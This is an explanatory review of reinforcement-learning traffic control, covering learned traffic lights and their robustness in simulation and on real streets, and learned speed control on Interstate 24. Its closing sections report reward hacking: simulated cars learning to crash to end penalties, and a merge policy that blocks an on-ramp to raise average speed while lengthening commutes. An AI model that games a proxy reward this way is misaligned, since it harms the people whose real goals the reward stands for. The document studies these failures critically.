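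These tests suggest that every part helps, but the paper reports the results only as training curves, without final numbers. The second test also removed attention and memory together. A light without memory is worse at judging how its own traffic is changing, so some of the drop in performance may be unrelated to its neighbours.

Better observations account for part of the lead. Adding the six numbers per lane to SocialLight and to independent learners shortened trips in New York for both. Giving CoLight more detailed traffic data, while keeping its attention mechanism the same, cut the average trip there from 1,222 to 1,025 seconds. In Jinan, this version of CoLight averaged 254 seconds, the same as max pressure, a hand-written rule, when that rule also counted approaching cars.

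The detailed data doesn't have to be very accurate. Zhang and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 30 metres to the position of the first moving car in each lane, and travel times rose by little more than 2 per cent.

Every junction in these networks has four roads with three lanes each, and all the lights decide at the same moment, which makes it easy for them to share one policy. The junctions in Chu and colleagues' Monaco network varied more, with between two and six phases, and each light learned its own policy. Zhang and colleagues plan to extend CoordLight to mixed networks in which lights act at different times.

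## Do learned traffic lights work at city scale and on real streets?

Learned traffic lights can control thousands of simulated junctions at once, and in simulation they often beat conventional control. They frequently lose that advantage when the traffic or equipment differs from what they were trained on, and there is little evidence from real streets.

### Thousands of junctions

In 2020, *Toward A Thousand Lights* tested its method, MPLight, on a simulation of Manhattan with 2,510 traffic lights. All the lights shared one neural network, as in CoLight. The HALO system has since controlled slightly more lights.

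Network size is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, at least in simulation. But a method that runs on 2,510 junctions may still control them badly. In the CoordLight tests, traffic was often slower under MPLight than under max pressure.

### The choice of test junctions

Results also depend on where researchers test. In 2021, James Ault and Guni Sharon created the RESCO benchmark to compare methods on the same simulated streets, taken from models of Cologne and Ingolstadt. Earlier algorithms performed poorly on the irregular junctions and under different assumptions about sensors. Q-learning with a separate network for each light beat them in many cases.

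A year later, Jayawardana and colleagues showed in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* that testing methods at only a few junctions can give a misleading ranking. Junctions differ in layout and traffic, and the ranking often changed substantially when the researchers evaluated the methods on a whole family of junctions. Suppose method 1 cuts delay by 20 per cent at two junctions but increases it by 5 per cent at eight others, while method 2 cuts it by 5 per cent at all ten. A test at the first two junctions would favour method 1, although its average gain over all ten is zero.

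### Against well-timed actuated lights

Many studies compare learned lights only with a fixed plan. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) compares them with a stronger baseline, actuated lights, which respond to detectors. The researchers optimised the actuated lights' settings for each traffic pattern with Synchro, a signal-timing program.

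The learner also had to obey the rules of a real American signal controller. These controllers divide the eight main movements at a junction into two groups, called rings, and give green to one movement from each ring at a time. Both rings must finish with one street, main or side, before either starts on the other. This rule, called the barrier, leaves eight permitted pairs of movements. The learner picked the next pair, and the software blocked any choice that would break the barrier rule or cut short a minimum green time.

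The learner cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent on the traffic pattern it had trained on. Delay fell least for cars going straight along the main road (11 to 14 per cent), and fell by 23 to 32 per cent for cars from the side street. Some of this advantage may come from better data, since the learner receives a count of the vehicles in every lane. A city would need video detection or connected cars to supply those counts.

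Kwesiga and colleagues then tested their learners on unfamiliar traffic. They had trained one learner on a single traffic pattern and another on three. The second needed about 1,250 episodes to settle instead of 500, but did about as well on the pattern both had trained on. On a very different pattern (a dissimilarity of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1), the learner trained on one pattern caused longer delays than actuated lights for eastbound cars going straight or turning left. The learner trained on three patterns still beat actuated lights for most movements. It did slightly worse than them on two left turns that only 60 vehicles an hour used, because its reward counted total delay and those turns contributed little to it.

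The paper describes the second learner as consistently better than actuated control under highly dissimilar traffic. This slightly overstates the result, given the two left turns. The test pattern was also closer to what this learner had trained on, because one of its three training patterns had a dissimilarity of only 0.35 from the test pattern. The comparison is still a good argument for varied training, but it covers only one invented junction with uncalibrated simulated drivers.

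### Training on difficult traffic

*Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* trains a second program to find traffic that the lights handle badly, instead of choosing varied traffic by hand. Every ten minutes, this program receives the average speed and density at each of the nine simulated Athens junctions and mixes eight demand patterns to create the traffic for the next ten minutes. Its reward is the total time vehicles spend waiting. After it has learned to cause long waits, the lights train again on the mixtures it selects.

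Under their worst demand pattern, the original lights left an average of 105 cars queuing in the network. The retrained lights left 51 under their own worst pattern, a reduction of 51 per cent. On a pattern based on the city of Sioux Falls, which neither set of lights had been trained on, retraining cut the average number of queuing cars from 66 to 38.

However, the original lights had trained only on evenly spread traffic, so any training on the eight patterns might have helped. The paper doesn't test lights trained on all eight equally often, which would show whether the second program adds anything over this simpler training. It also doesn't compare the lights with conventional control. The second program learned to exploit the original lights and then stopped learning, so it may have missed new weaknesses in the retrained ones.

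### Missing lane data

A light can also fail in ordinary traffic if its sensors fail. *HALight* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the data for randomly chosen lanes on two simulated networks in Hangzhou, with 9 and 16 junctions. Unlike the uniform junctions in the CoordLight tests, these differ from one another in their lanes and phases, and the smaller network includes two T-junctions.

HALight gives every light its own policy, with a memory of earlier observations and short messages from adjacent lights. If a lane's detector stops sending data, the light can still use both. The table shows the average travel time in seconds on the smaller network in heavy traffic.

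| Controller | All data | 20% missing | 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 212 | 212 | 212 |
| One shared policy, Q-learning | 190 | 288 | Did not converge |
| Separate policies, MAPPO | 189 | 211 | 210 |
| HALight | 189 | 199 | 208 |

With complete data, all three learners were about 11 per cent faster than the fixed plan. With 40 per cent of the data missing, HALight was only 2 per cent faster, a difference much smaller than the variation in its results between traffic samples. The shared policy was already slower than the fixed plan with 10 per cent missing. On the larger network, HALight was still nearly 6 per cent faster than the fixed plan with 40 per cent missing.

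These leads are probably too large, because the simulation has no yellow light between phases, so a learner can switch every ten seconds without losing green time. The fixed plan is also the only conventional controller in the comparison.

### From one simulator to another

Streets can differ from simulations in more ways than noisy sensors and unusual traffic. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested 33 such differences, one setting at a time. They trained lights in the simulator CityFlow and then moved them to another simulator, SUMO, which stood in for the real world. Before these tests, they adjusted the simulated vehicles until travel times under the trained lights differed by 0.3 to 19 seconds between the two simulators. Larger losses in the later tests should therefore come mainly from the differences they introduced.

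The benchmark has ten road networks, each with 1 to 16 lights, in Cologne, Ingolstadt, Hangzhou, and the Arizona cities of Tempe and Bullhead City. It groups the differences into four gaps: what a light observes, how the equipment carries out its commands, how vehicles respond, and what the city wants from the light. The table splits the command gap into two parts.

| What differs from training | Settings |
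|---|---|
| Observations | 16: random errors in the data, detectors stuck at zero, detectors with a range of 10 to 100 metres, and combinations of these |
| Timing of commands | 4: phase changes take effect after 20, 30, 40 or 60 seconds |
| Permitted phase changes | 5: rules based on real American signal plans |
| Vehicle behaviour | 4: light loads, heavy loads, rain and snow |
| Goal | 4: more weight on efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness |

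Some of these settings are quite realistic. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which a quarter produced no data and the rest missed 29 per cent of their measurements on average. Others are extreme. In the snow setting, cars accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared and take about 27 seconds to reach 48 km/h, compared with 5 seconds in normal conditions.

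The researchers tested two learners (standard Q-learning with a neural network, and PressLight) and 18 remedies for the gaps. Each remedy could use up to 300 further episodes of simulated traffic, with at most 100 in SUMO. Each episode lasts an hour, so running the SUMO episodes on a real street instead could take up to 100 hours of traffic during development.

Every gap made performance worse. Delayed commands typically increased travel time the most, while restrictions on phase changes had one of the smallest effects. The losses tended to be largest in congested networks, probably because a wrong decision there leaves a queue that later decisions cannot quickly clear.

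### Why delays hurt, and why prediction helps

The lights in the benchmark make a decision every ten seconds. When a light makes its next decision, two earlier commands have not yet taken effect if the delay is 20 seconds, and six if it is 60 seconds.

Suppose a traffic light's sensors detect 12 cars waiting on the north–south road and 6 on the east–west road, and 20 seconds of north–south green is already scheduled but hasn't begun. If one car leaves every two seconds, 10 of the 12 will be gone by the time a new command takes effect. If 3 more cars have joined the east–west queue by then, 2 cars will be waiting north–south and 9 east–west, so the new command should be green for east–west. A controller that responds to the current queues schedules more green for north–south instead, mostly for an almost empty road. The same error later occurs in the other direction.

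But a delay doesn't hide anything the light needs to know. The light still sees the current queues, and it knows which commands it has sent. The remedy called Delayed-Q uses both to predict the traffic at the moment when its next command will take effect. With two pending commands, a₁ and a₂, it calculates

ŝ₁ = f(s, a₁), then ŝ₂ = f(ŝ₁, a₂)

where s is the current state, f is a learned model of how traffic changes in one step, and ŝ₁ and ŝ₂ are predictions. The light then chooses the action with the highest value Q(ŝ₂, a), as if the predicted traffic were already there. Another remedy, PRLight, predicts the traffic after the delay in a single step.

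Delayed-Q and PRLight both removed most of the extra travel time. Two simpler remedies without prediction helped much less, which shows that the prediction matters. One gave the light the same amount of extra training without any delay, and the other trained it with the delay but still let it act on the current observation. Delayed-Q and PRLight worked even though they always assumed a delay of 20 seconds and the real delay was up to 60, so a partly outdated prediction is apparently much better than none.

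Restrictions on phase changes are also easy to handle, because the rules are known in advance. Without a fix, a learned light may request a forbidden change, and the controller then ignores the request and keeps the current phase. Action shielding instead picks the highest-rated phase that the rules allow at that moment. It worked best when the light had also trained under many random sets of rules.

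### When a remedy makes things worse

Except for the command gap, no remedy helped on every network and in every setting. For example, a detector stuck at zero reads the same as one over an empty lane. A program can guess the number of cars in that lane from the other lanes, but several different queues may fit the same data.

One type of remedy, called reconstruction, trains a neural network to guess the true observation from a corrupted one, and the light acts on that guess. Reconstruction had the lowest typical loss among the remedies for sensor problems. Several other remedies compress the observation into a summary that should stay similar whether or not the sensors work properly. This can backfire if the summary also leaves out differences that matter, such as whether a lane is empty or full.

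Domain randomization trains the light under many random faults so that no particular fault disrupts it. At the single junction in Ingolstadt, it made traffic much slower. With detectors that reached 100 metres, the average trip took 36 seconds without any remedy and 154 seconds with domain randomization. The junction is the least congested in the benchmark and the original light already performed well, so there was little to gain. The light may have learned a cautious policy for serious faults that didn't occur in the test.

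Randomization worked much better than reconstruction for PressLight on the Hangzhou network of 16 lights. When all three types of sensor problem occurred together, travel times were 88 to 106 seconds above the level in CityFlow with randomization, and 232 to 328 seconds above it with reconstruction. Al Rafi and colleagues conclude that remedies that estimate what has changed tend to do better than those that try to make the light insensitive to change. This holds for the typical results, but an engineer could not rely on it to choose a remedy for a particular network.

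Part of the remedies' apparent harm may come from how the benchmark measures it. The benchmark evaluated each untreated light only once, so a light could do well because of which detectors happened to fail. At four of the five single junctions, the untreated light's travel time was exactly the same at a 5 per cent failure rate as at 20 per cent, presumably because the same detectors failed both times. The remedies' results are averages over their five best versions, which favours them, so the cases in which they still lost are hard to dismiss entirely. But every result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

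Changing the goal caused a different problem, because a light trained to shorten queues doesn't account for the city's other goals, such as cutting emissions. The three remedies had only the city's overall score at the end of each hour to work from. Two of them scored worse than the original light. The third estimated how much weight the city gave to each goal and then retrained the light. It never did worse than the original, but only because it could keep the original light if retraining didn't help.

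The researchers also found a flaw in their fairness goal. At first, it penalised differences in the number of cars that got through the junction from each approach road. A completely gridlocked junction therefore scored well, since every road was equally stuck. They fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting time.

### Did the lights still beat conventional control?

The benchmark includes max pressure and a fixed plan for reference, and comparing a learned light with them gives a better idea of its practical value than the size of its losses. In CityFlow, before anything changed, the Q-learning lights had shorter travel times than max pressure on all ten networks. The table gives average travel times in seconds for some of the SUMO tests. The best remedy is the one that did best in each test, which a city could not know in advance.

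| Network and change | No remedy | Best remedy | Max pressure | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, 1 light, 100-metre detectors | 2,333 | 127 | 123 | 183 |
| Tempe, 16 lights, large random data errors | 240 | 113 | 95 | 133 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 lights, snow | 305 | 165 | 166 | 290 |
| Cologne, 3 lights, 5% detector failure rate | 144 | 73 | 1,257 | 169 |
| Hangzhou, 16 lights, 20% detector failure rate | 450 | 527 | 587 | 559 |

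In the Bullhead City failure, only 81 vehicles completed their trips in an hour, compared with more than 1,300 after most of the remedies. The detectors in this test reached further than most real ones. Al Rafi and colleagues give typical ranges of about 60 metres for video systems and up to 35 metres for detectors in the road surface. But PressLight needed only 131 seconds at the same junction under the same conditions, so the cause was probably something this one Q-learning light had learned, rather than a general problem with learned control.

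Max pressure beat the untreated Q-learning lights in 29 of 40 tests with random errors in the data, and in 32 of 40 with short-range detectors. The Q-learning lights won 23 of 40 tests when vehicles behaved differently, or 32 with the best remedy in each test. They also won 24 of the 40 tests with failed detectors and tied one. Failed detectors are a weakness for max pressure because a queue that they report as zero creates no pressure and may wait a very long time for a green light.

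The fixed plan needs no detectors. When each detector had a 70 per cent chance of failing, the fixed plan beat the Q-learning lights, with or without a remedy, on nine of the ten networks. A city that installed learned lights would therefore be wise to keep a fixed plan ready and switch to it when many detectors fail.

These results also depend heavily on the choice of junctions. With random data errors, the learner did better than max pressure at every error level on the single junction in Cologne, but worse at every level on the 16 lights in Hangzhou.

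Even the choice of simulator can change how the methods rank. At the single Hangzhou junction, max pressure took 292 seconds in CityFlow but only 129 in SUMO, with small errors in its data. The researchers had matched the two simulators for the learned lights but not for max pressure. If results for a simple rule can differ this much between simulators, they could also change on a real street in ways the benchmark doesn't test. The benchmark also leaves out pedestrians and tests each gap between simulation and reality separately, while a real junction could have a slow controller, a broken detector and snow on the same morning.

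### Real streets

Beijing reported in 2026 that speeds had risen by 21 per cent and a congestion index had fallen by 19 per cent at 13 junctions. These figures alone don't show that machine learning helped, because they could have come from lights that learned together, lights that learned separately or a newly calculated fixed plan. To tell which, an outsider would need to know which algorithm set the lights, what it replaced and how it was trained.

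Traffic changes with the season, school holidays and roadworks, so a city also needs to measure speeds at similar junctions where it didn't change the lights. If speeds there had risen by 15 per cent over the same period, the new lights would account for a gain of only about 5 per cent (1.21/1.15 = 1.05). If the old signal plan was out of date, a traffic engineer might have achieved much of the improvement by retiming it.

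A stronger trial would switch the same junctions between learned control and recently optimised conventional control on randomly chosen days. In many cities the right comparison would be SCOOT or SCATS, two widely used systems that continuously adjust signal timing to the traffic. None of the four tests from 2025 and 2026 described above includes either.

Engineers have taken some steps to bring learned controllers from simulation to real streets. Al Rafi and colleagues describe systems that combine a calibrated model of one site with real demand data, estimates that correct for faulty detectors, and signal programs that local rules permit. Other systems connect a commercial signal controller to a simulator, so the learner works with real hardware while the cars remain virtual. This can expose problems such as delayed commands before they hold up real drivers. But each of these systems was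 built for one site and tested as a whole, so it is hard to tell which precautions helped and whether they would work elsewhere.

Kwesiga and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that several problems must be solved before learned traffic lights are ready for real streets. Their next steps are to coordinate several junctions and to test the lights with imperfect data and failed sensors.

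## What happens when cars with learned speed control join human drivers on a motorway?

On a test track, one car that holds a steady speed can smooth out the stop-and-go traffic of 20 human drivers. Learned controllers do the same on simulated motorways, and in November 2022 researchers installed one in each of almost 100 cars near Nashville. Traffic close behind those cars was steadier than traffic further back, but it is uncertain how much of the difference the cars caused. In this section, an AV is a car in which software sets the speed while a human steers.

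### Jams without an obstacle

In dense traffic, a driver who gets slightly too close to the car ahead brakes. The driver behind reacts a moment later and has to brake a little harder. If each driver's drop in speed is 5 per cent larger than that of the driver ahead, a drop of 1 km/h grows to about 11 km/h after 50 cars and 80 km/h after 90. Traffic moving at 80 km/h then stops, although nothing blocks the road. Cars leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam travels backwards as a wave.

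Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues showed this in 2008 with about 20 cars on a circular track that had no junctions or narrow points. Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009), in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam*, describe such an experiment in more detail. The cars started evenly spaced and at the same speed, and a jam appeared after roughly ten minutes.

Simulators can reproduce these waves with a car-following rule called the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets each simulated driver's acceleration:

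acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s is the gap to the car ahead, and Δv is how fast that gap is closing. The driver wants a gap of s\*, which consists of a minimum distance s₀, a time gap T and an extra margin when closing in. The constants a and b describe normal acceleration and braking.

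In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) use settings that make a driver at 10 metres per second want a gap of 14.4 metres. If the car ahead suddenly slows by 1 metre per second, the desired gap rises to 17.5 metres and the driver brakes at about 0.6 metres per second squared. Because the gap takes time to recover, the driver brakes for too long and ends up slower than the car ahead. With these settings, the overshoot grows from one car to the next.

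### One steady car on a ring

A driver can interrupt the wave by holding a steady speed while the car ahead speeds up and slows down. Suppose the car ahead alternates between 10 seconds at 10 metres per second and 10 seconds at 5. A car behind it that stays at 7.5 metres per second covers the same distance in the same time. The gap between them grows by 25 metres and then shrinks by the same amount, and the drivers further back can follow at a constant speed.

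Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track. They told the drivers to drive as if in rush hour and close any gap that opened, so that nobody would smooth the traffic on purpose. Once a wave formed, one car began to drive differently.

In experiment A, a program called FollowerStopper kept this car at a speed chosen by the researchers and slowed it only when the gap became too short. If the car ahead was moving at the same speed, the program began to slow the car at a gap of 6 metres and commanded a stop at 4.5 metres. When the car was closing in at 3 metres per second, these limits rose to 15 and 7.5 metres. In experiment B, a trained human driver tried to do the same. In experiment C, a program averaged the car's speed over the last 38 seconds, about one lap, and aimed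 for that average, or slightly more if the gap was large.

The table compares the first period with a wave to the best period under control.

| Experiment | Variation in speed | Fuel per km | Hard braking | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: program with a chosen speed | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| B: trained driver | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| C: program using its own average speed | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

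The one car clearly made the waves subside, since the wave in experiment A came back after the researchers switched the program off. The exact percentages are less reliable because they come from the best period, and each period lasted only a minute or two. When the program ran a second time at the same speed setting later in experiment A, fuel use was 32 per cent lower than during the wave, and the number of cars per hour was 6 per cent higher.

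The choice of speed also mattered a lot. At 7.5 metres per second, the controlled car matched the average speed of the traffic almost exactly. At 6.5, fewer cars got round the ring per hour than when the wave was present. At 8, the car kept catching up with the one ahead, so a wave formed again. A program that needs the right speed to within about a metre per second is hard to use on a motorway, where the right speed keeps changing.

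### From rings to open roads

None of the three ring experiments involved machine learning. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed Flow to find out what learning could add. Flow is free software that connects reinforcement learning programs to simulators such as SUMO, and it includes simple road layouts such as a ring, a merge and a bottleneck. Jang and colleagues report that hand-written controllers on the simulated ring did very well under the conditions they were designed for but did poorly under others. Even a simple neural network trained in Flow could smooth traffic at many densities, including some not used in training.

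The group then moved to open roads, where cars enter and leave. One simulation used a model of Interstate 210 in California with a low speed limit at the far end, which produced waves. Ten per cent of the cars were AVs, which learned together and were rewarded for low energy use. Each observed only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. When the speed limit was 5 metres per second, average fuel use for all cars fell by 25 per cent, and just as many cars got through. The AVs also worked well with other speed limits and other shares of AVs, although they had trained with only one speed limit and one share. FollowerStopper performed about as well at other speed limits, but only if it was given the limit.

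In 2020, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues applied multi-agent learning to a bottleneck modelled on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. Even a low share of cars with learned speed control let considerably more traffic through.

Open roads also exposed a problem with using average speed to measure success. The number of cars that get through per hour is the number of cars per kilometre times their average speed. On a ring, the number of cars per kilometre is fixed, so faster traffic always means that more cars get through. On an open road, a policy can also raise the average speed by keeping cars out. Suppose a kilometre of motorway carries 10 cars at 20 metres per second, or 720 cars an hour. If AVs near the entrance hold others back so that only 4 cars are on that kilometre, each may drive at 30 metres per second. The average speed has risen by half, but only 432 cars an hour get through.

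Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021) showed in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* that a congestion measure from earlier research could be manipulated in this way when vehicles were able to join and leave the road. They replaced it with a measure of how efficiently traffic passes through the whole network. They also scaled the simulation from tens of vehicles to hundreds by training on smaller pieces of road and transferring what the policy had learned. Their distributed policy, in which each car decides for itself, reduced congestion compared with human-driven traffic.

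A policy trained on one level of traffic could still fail on another. In a follow-up paper, *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction* (2021), Zhang, Macke and colleagues trained a policy that worked with different amounts of traffic, shares of AVs and road layouts, including multi-lane roads. Extra lanes make smoothing harder because other drivers can move into the gap an AV leaves, which they could not do on the ring.

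### How the Interstate 24 controller learned

The researchers behind the ring experiment and Flow began working together in 2019 on a project called CIRCLES. The project aimed to make motorway traffic at least 10 per cent more energy-efficient, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025). For the project's test on Interstate 24, Jang and colleagues trained one car with PPO, the single-agent algorithm on which IPPO and MAPPO are based, and copied the finished policy to the whole fleet instead of training the cars together.

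Training took place in a simple one-lane simulator. The front car replayed a drive recorded on Interstate 24, the AV followed it, and 24 simulated human drivers followed the AV. The group had recorded 8.8 hours of suitable driving, but *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes training on only four recordings with clear waves, in random 50-second pieces. Free-flowing traffic would have diluted the training because it contains no waves to smooth.

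Training a single car among simulated drivers who follow a fixed rule avoids both non-stationarity and the credit assignment problem, but the car never trains with other AVs. This seems to do little harm in simulation. When Jang and colleagues put ten copies of an earlier version of the controller into a line of 200 cars, the waves became weaker after each AV, and fuel economy improved by 12.7 per cent.

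The final version worked through the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed but slows down behind other cars. The policy changed the set speed and following distance rather than controlling the accelerator directly. It observed whether there was a car within about 80 metres ahead, but not the exact gap. This made it usable in many more cars, and the manufacturer's safety functions stayed in place.

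Each car received target speeds from a central server and did not communicate with the other cars. The server combined reports from the fleet with commercial traffic data that was about three minutes old. A wave that moves backwards at 20 km/h travels a kilometre in that time, so the server had to estimate where it had gone. The cars may not have needed the server's data, because another candidate policy that observed only a car's immediate surroundings learned to imitate a controller with network-wide data. It saved 14.5 per cent of energy in simulation, compared with 16.6 per cent for the controller it imitated.

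### Five versions of the reward

The first version of the reward subtracted points for the AV's own fuel use and for strong acceleration. The simulated cars learned to crash, because every reward was negative and ending the run stopped the penalties. For the second version, Jang and colleagues added a constant of 1 to the reward at every step and penalized gaps that were too short or too long. The cars still crashed and left large gaps, and under most of the policies they used more fuel than human drivers.

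The third version counted the fuel use of the AV and the 24 cars behind it, and looked further ahead in time. The crashes stopped, and fuel economy for the whole group improved by 20 per cent. But the AV now kept the longest gap the rules allowed, so the fourth version added a small penalty for distance. The version that went on the road used the reward

r = 1 − c₁·a² − c₂·(v − v\*)² − c₃·E − c₄·g

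where a is the acceleration, v\* is the server's target speed, E is the average fuel use of the AV and the cars behind it, and g is 1 if the gap is outside the permitted range and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ set the weights. Unlike a selfish route-choosing car, this learner therefore gains from helping the drivers behind it.

One candidate policy cut fuel use in free-flowing traffic by 25 to 29 per cent, but only by driving slowly. Average speed fell from 72 mph to between 47 and 52 mph. The researchers therefore used it only below 60 mph and switched to a second learned policy above that speed.

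They tested this combination in simulation with 4 per cent AVs. When the front car drove in stop-and-go waves, all the cars together used 17 to 23 per cent less fuel per mile, and average speed fell by about 2 per cent. At a bottleneck, fuel use fell by only 3 per cent, but 15 per cent more cars got through. In free-flowing traffic, fuel use did not change. In a separate simulation based on a recorded drive in congested traffic, fuel economy improved by 9.1 per cent.

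### A week on Interstate 24

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 97 of the 100 cars in the test had the learned controller, but Jang and colleagues give the figure as 100. The researchers hired more than 150 drivers, who drove in assigned lanes during the morning rush hour and switched the controller on when they reached their lane. Cars that took an exit went back to ordinary cruise control.

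The fleet did not run the learned controller every day:

| Day in November 2022 | Main fleet | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 | More than 80 cars with ordinary cruise control | Faults in the learned system, which ran in 5 other cars |
| Tuesday 15 | None | Bad weather |
| Wednesday 16 | More than 80 cars with the learned controller | Server offline for about 10 minutes |
| Thursday 17 | More than 80 cars with the learned controller | Server slow or not responding |
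| Friday 18 | 100 cars with the learned controller | None recorded |

The controllers were active 38 per cent of the time on Wednesday and 78 per cent on Thursday. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to drivers growing more comfortable with the system and to more reliable delivery of traffic information. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the server problems that Jang and colleagues list for Thursday.

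I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 cameras on tall poles along 4.2 miles of the motorway, recorded the results. Software turned the video into about 600,000 vehicle paths each morning. The paths average 311 metres, and most cover only part of the road because the software loses track of vehicles under bridges and between groups of cameras.

### Did the cars smooth the traffic?

Lee and colleagues' traffic maps show waves still moving back along the motorway on both days they present. The researchers had not expected the waves to disappear, because so few of the cars were AVs. They do point to some encouraging episodes. On Wednesday at about 7 a.m., for example, a wave weakened as it reached two active AVs, grew while it passed four AVs with the controller off, and weakened again when it met several active ones.

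One would expect such episodes if the controller worked, but waves also grow and shrink without AVs. In another of the paper's examples, fuel use was very high on one stretch while every AV there was inactive, but drivers may have switched the controller off because traffic was bad.

To look for a more systematic effect, Jang and colleagues calculated each vehicle's distance to the nearest active AV ahead, using traffic from 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday to Friday. Vehicles close behind an AV varied less in speed and burned fuel at a lower rate than those further back. By their measure, the spread of speeds and accelerations in Friday's slower traffic was 10.2 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind an AV and 14.4 for those 300 to 600 metres behind.

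That is a difference of 29 per cent in the right direction. However, vehicles near an AV may differ from the others for reasons unrelated to the controller. Cars are closer together in slow traffic, so a sample of cars near an AV will contain more slow traffic. The AVs also drove in particular lanes.

Another weakness of the fuel result is that it measures fuel per second rather than per kilometre, and traffic close behind the AVs was slower. Suppose one car drives at 25 metres per second and burns 1.5 grams of fuel per second, while another drives at 20 and burns 1.3. The slower car burns less per second but more per kilometre, 65 grams compared with 60. Lee and colleagues calculated fuel per distance for their maps, but they used it to examine individual waves and did not report an overall saving on that measure.

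The fuel figures for ordinary traffic are also estimates, calculated from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration, so their accuracy depends heavily on the energy models used. On flat roads, these models' results are within 4 per cent of those from more detailed simulation software.

To measure the cars' effect on traffic, the researchers would need to know how it would have moved without them. Jang and colleagues say that comparing different days is a poor substitute because traffic varies too much. They still compare Friday with Tuesday, when the main fleet stayed off the road, and find that speeds were more even on Friday. They acknowledge that Tuesday's bad weather may have affected the data, and they call their findings preliminary.

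Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page presents the test as a demonstration that AVs making up about 5 per cent of traffic can smooth waves. The papers support a weaker conclusion, that traffic behind the AVs looked smoother and that the AVs are a plausible cause. As with traffic lights, switching all the controllers on and off together at random times would have given much stronger evidence.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that a car with a hand-written controller, driving in one of four lanes in the same test, reduced the variation in speed around it. Even a clear effect from the cars with learned control would therefore not have shown that learning was necessary.

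Learners working as a group have since controlled speed-limit signs on the same motorway. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) uses the I-24 MOTION cameras to examine how well these signs warn drivers of slow traffic ahead. Signs can reach every driver without changes to the cars, but drivers may ignore them.

More recent work deals with differences between vehicles. In a simulation in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), a car with learned speed control drives third in a line of human-driven cars and is meant to damp the waves that start with the first car. Its weight, air resistance, engine response and tyre grip can vary. A policy trained for one car might brake too late in a heavier one or on a wet road.

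### Blocking the on-ramp

Jang and colleagues noticed their faulty rewards because the simulated cars crashed or left huge gaps, but some faults are harder to spot. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied learners that pursue a proxy, a reward that resembles but differs from the designer's real goal. They created nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments, trained learners on each and scored them on the real goal.

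The proxies had three kinds of fault, which the paper illustrates with traffic. Suppose the designer wants short commutes and, to limit emissions, little acceleration. The reward may include both but give one the wrong weight. It may replace commute time with something similar, such as average speed. Or it may measure the right thing over too small an area, such as a single stretch of road.

In the merge experiment, cars joined a motorway from an on-ramp, and a learned policy controlled some of the vehicles. The policy was trained to increase average speed, as a proxy for the real goal of short commutes. Weaker policies let the ramp traffic merge, but more capable ones learned to block it so that cars already on the motorway could drive fast.

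By blocking a ramp, an AV can raise the average speed, which is the proxy, even as the average trip gets longer. Suppose 10 cars are on the motorway and 2 are on the ramp. If the two merge, all 12 drive at 20 metres per second and need 50 seconds for the next kilometre. If an AV blocks the ramp, the 10 cars drive at 30 metres per second and the 2 stand still, so the average speed is 25, a quarter higher. If the two wait five minutes before they can go, the average time for the kilometre is 83 seconds, two thirds longer than if they had merged straight away.

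As Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt made the policy's neural network larger, performance on the real goal fell abruptly, a kind of change they call a phase transition. Beyond a certain size, the policy switched from merging to blocking, and commute times became much worse. A likely explanation is that the policy has to find and sustain a complete block before the proxy rewards it. A car that blocks the ramp for a few seconds only delays the merge and sends a denser group of cars onto the motorway.

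This makes the fault hard to catch by testing. A designer who tried the reward on a small network would see average speed and commute time improve together. The same reward could fail after an upgrade to a larger network, even as the score the designer was tracking improved further.

The on-ramp policy is a more serious warning than the cars that crashed, because it exploits other road users instead of a flaw in the simulated run. It is still a simulation result. On a real road, drivers stuck behind a stationary AV would soon complain, and on Interstate 24 the permitted range of gaps limited how far an AV could hold back. Milder versions, such as an AV that makes merging slightly more difficult for everyone, would be harder to notice.

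### Keeping close to human driving

A different reward might fix this, but it may have a fault of its own, as Sim2Signal's first fairness goal did. Candidates include commute time itself, which is at least as hard to learn from here as it is for traffic lights, and the traffic measure of Cui and colleagues.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, look for a method that works even with an imperfect reward. They call a proxy reward reasonable if it is correlated with the real goal under ordinary behaviour, which in the traffic simulator is typical human driving. Average speed qualifies because human drivers have shorter commutes when traffic is faster. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy does worse on the real goal than ordinary behaviour, as the policy trained on average speed did.

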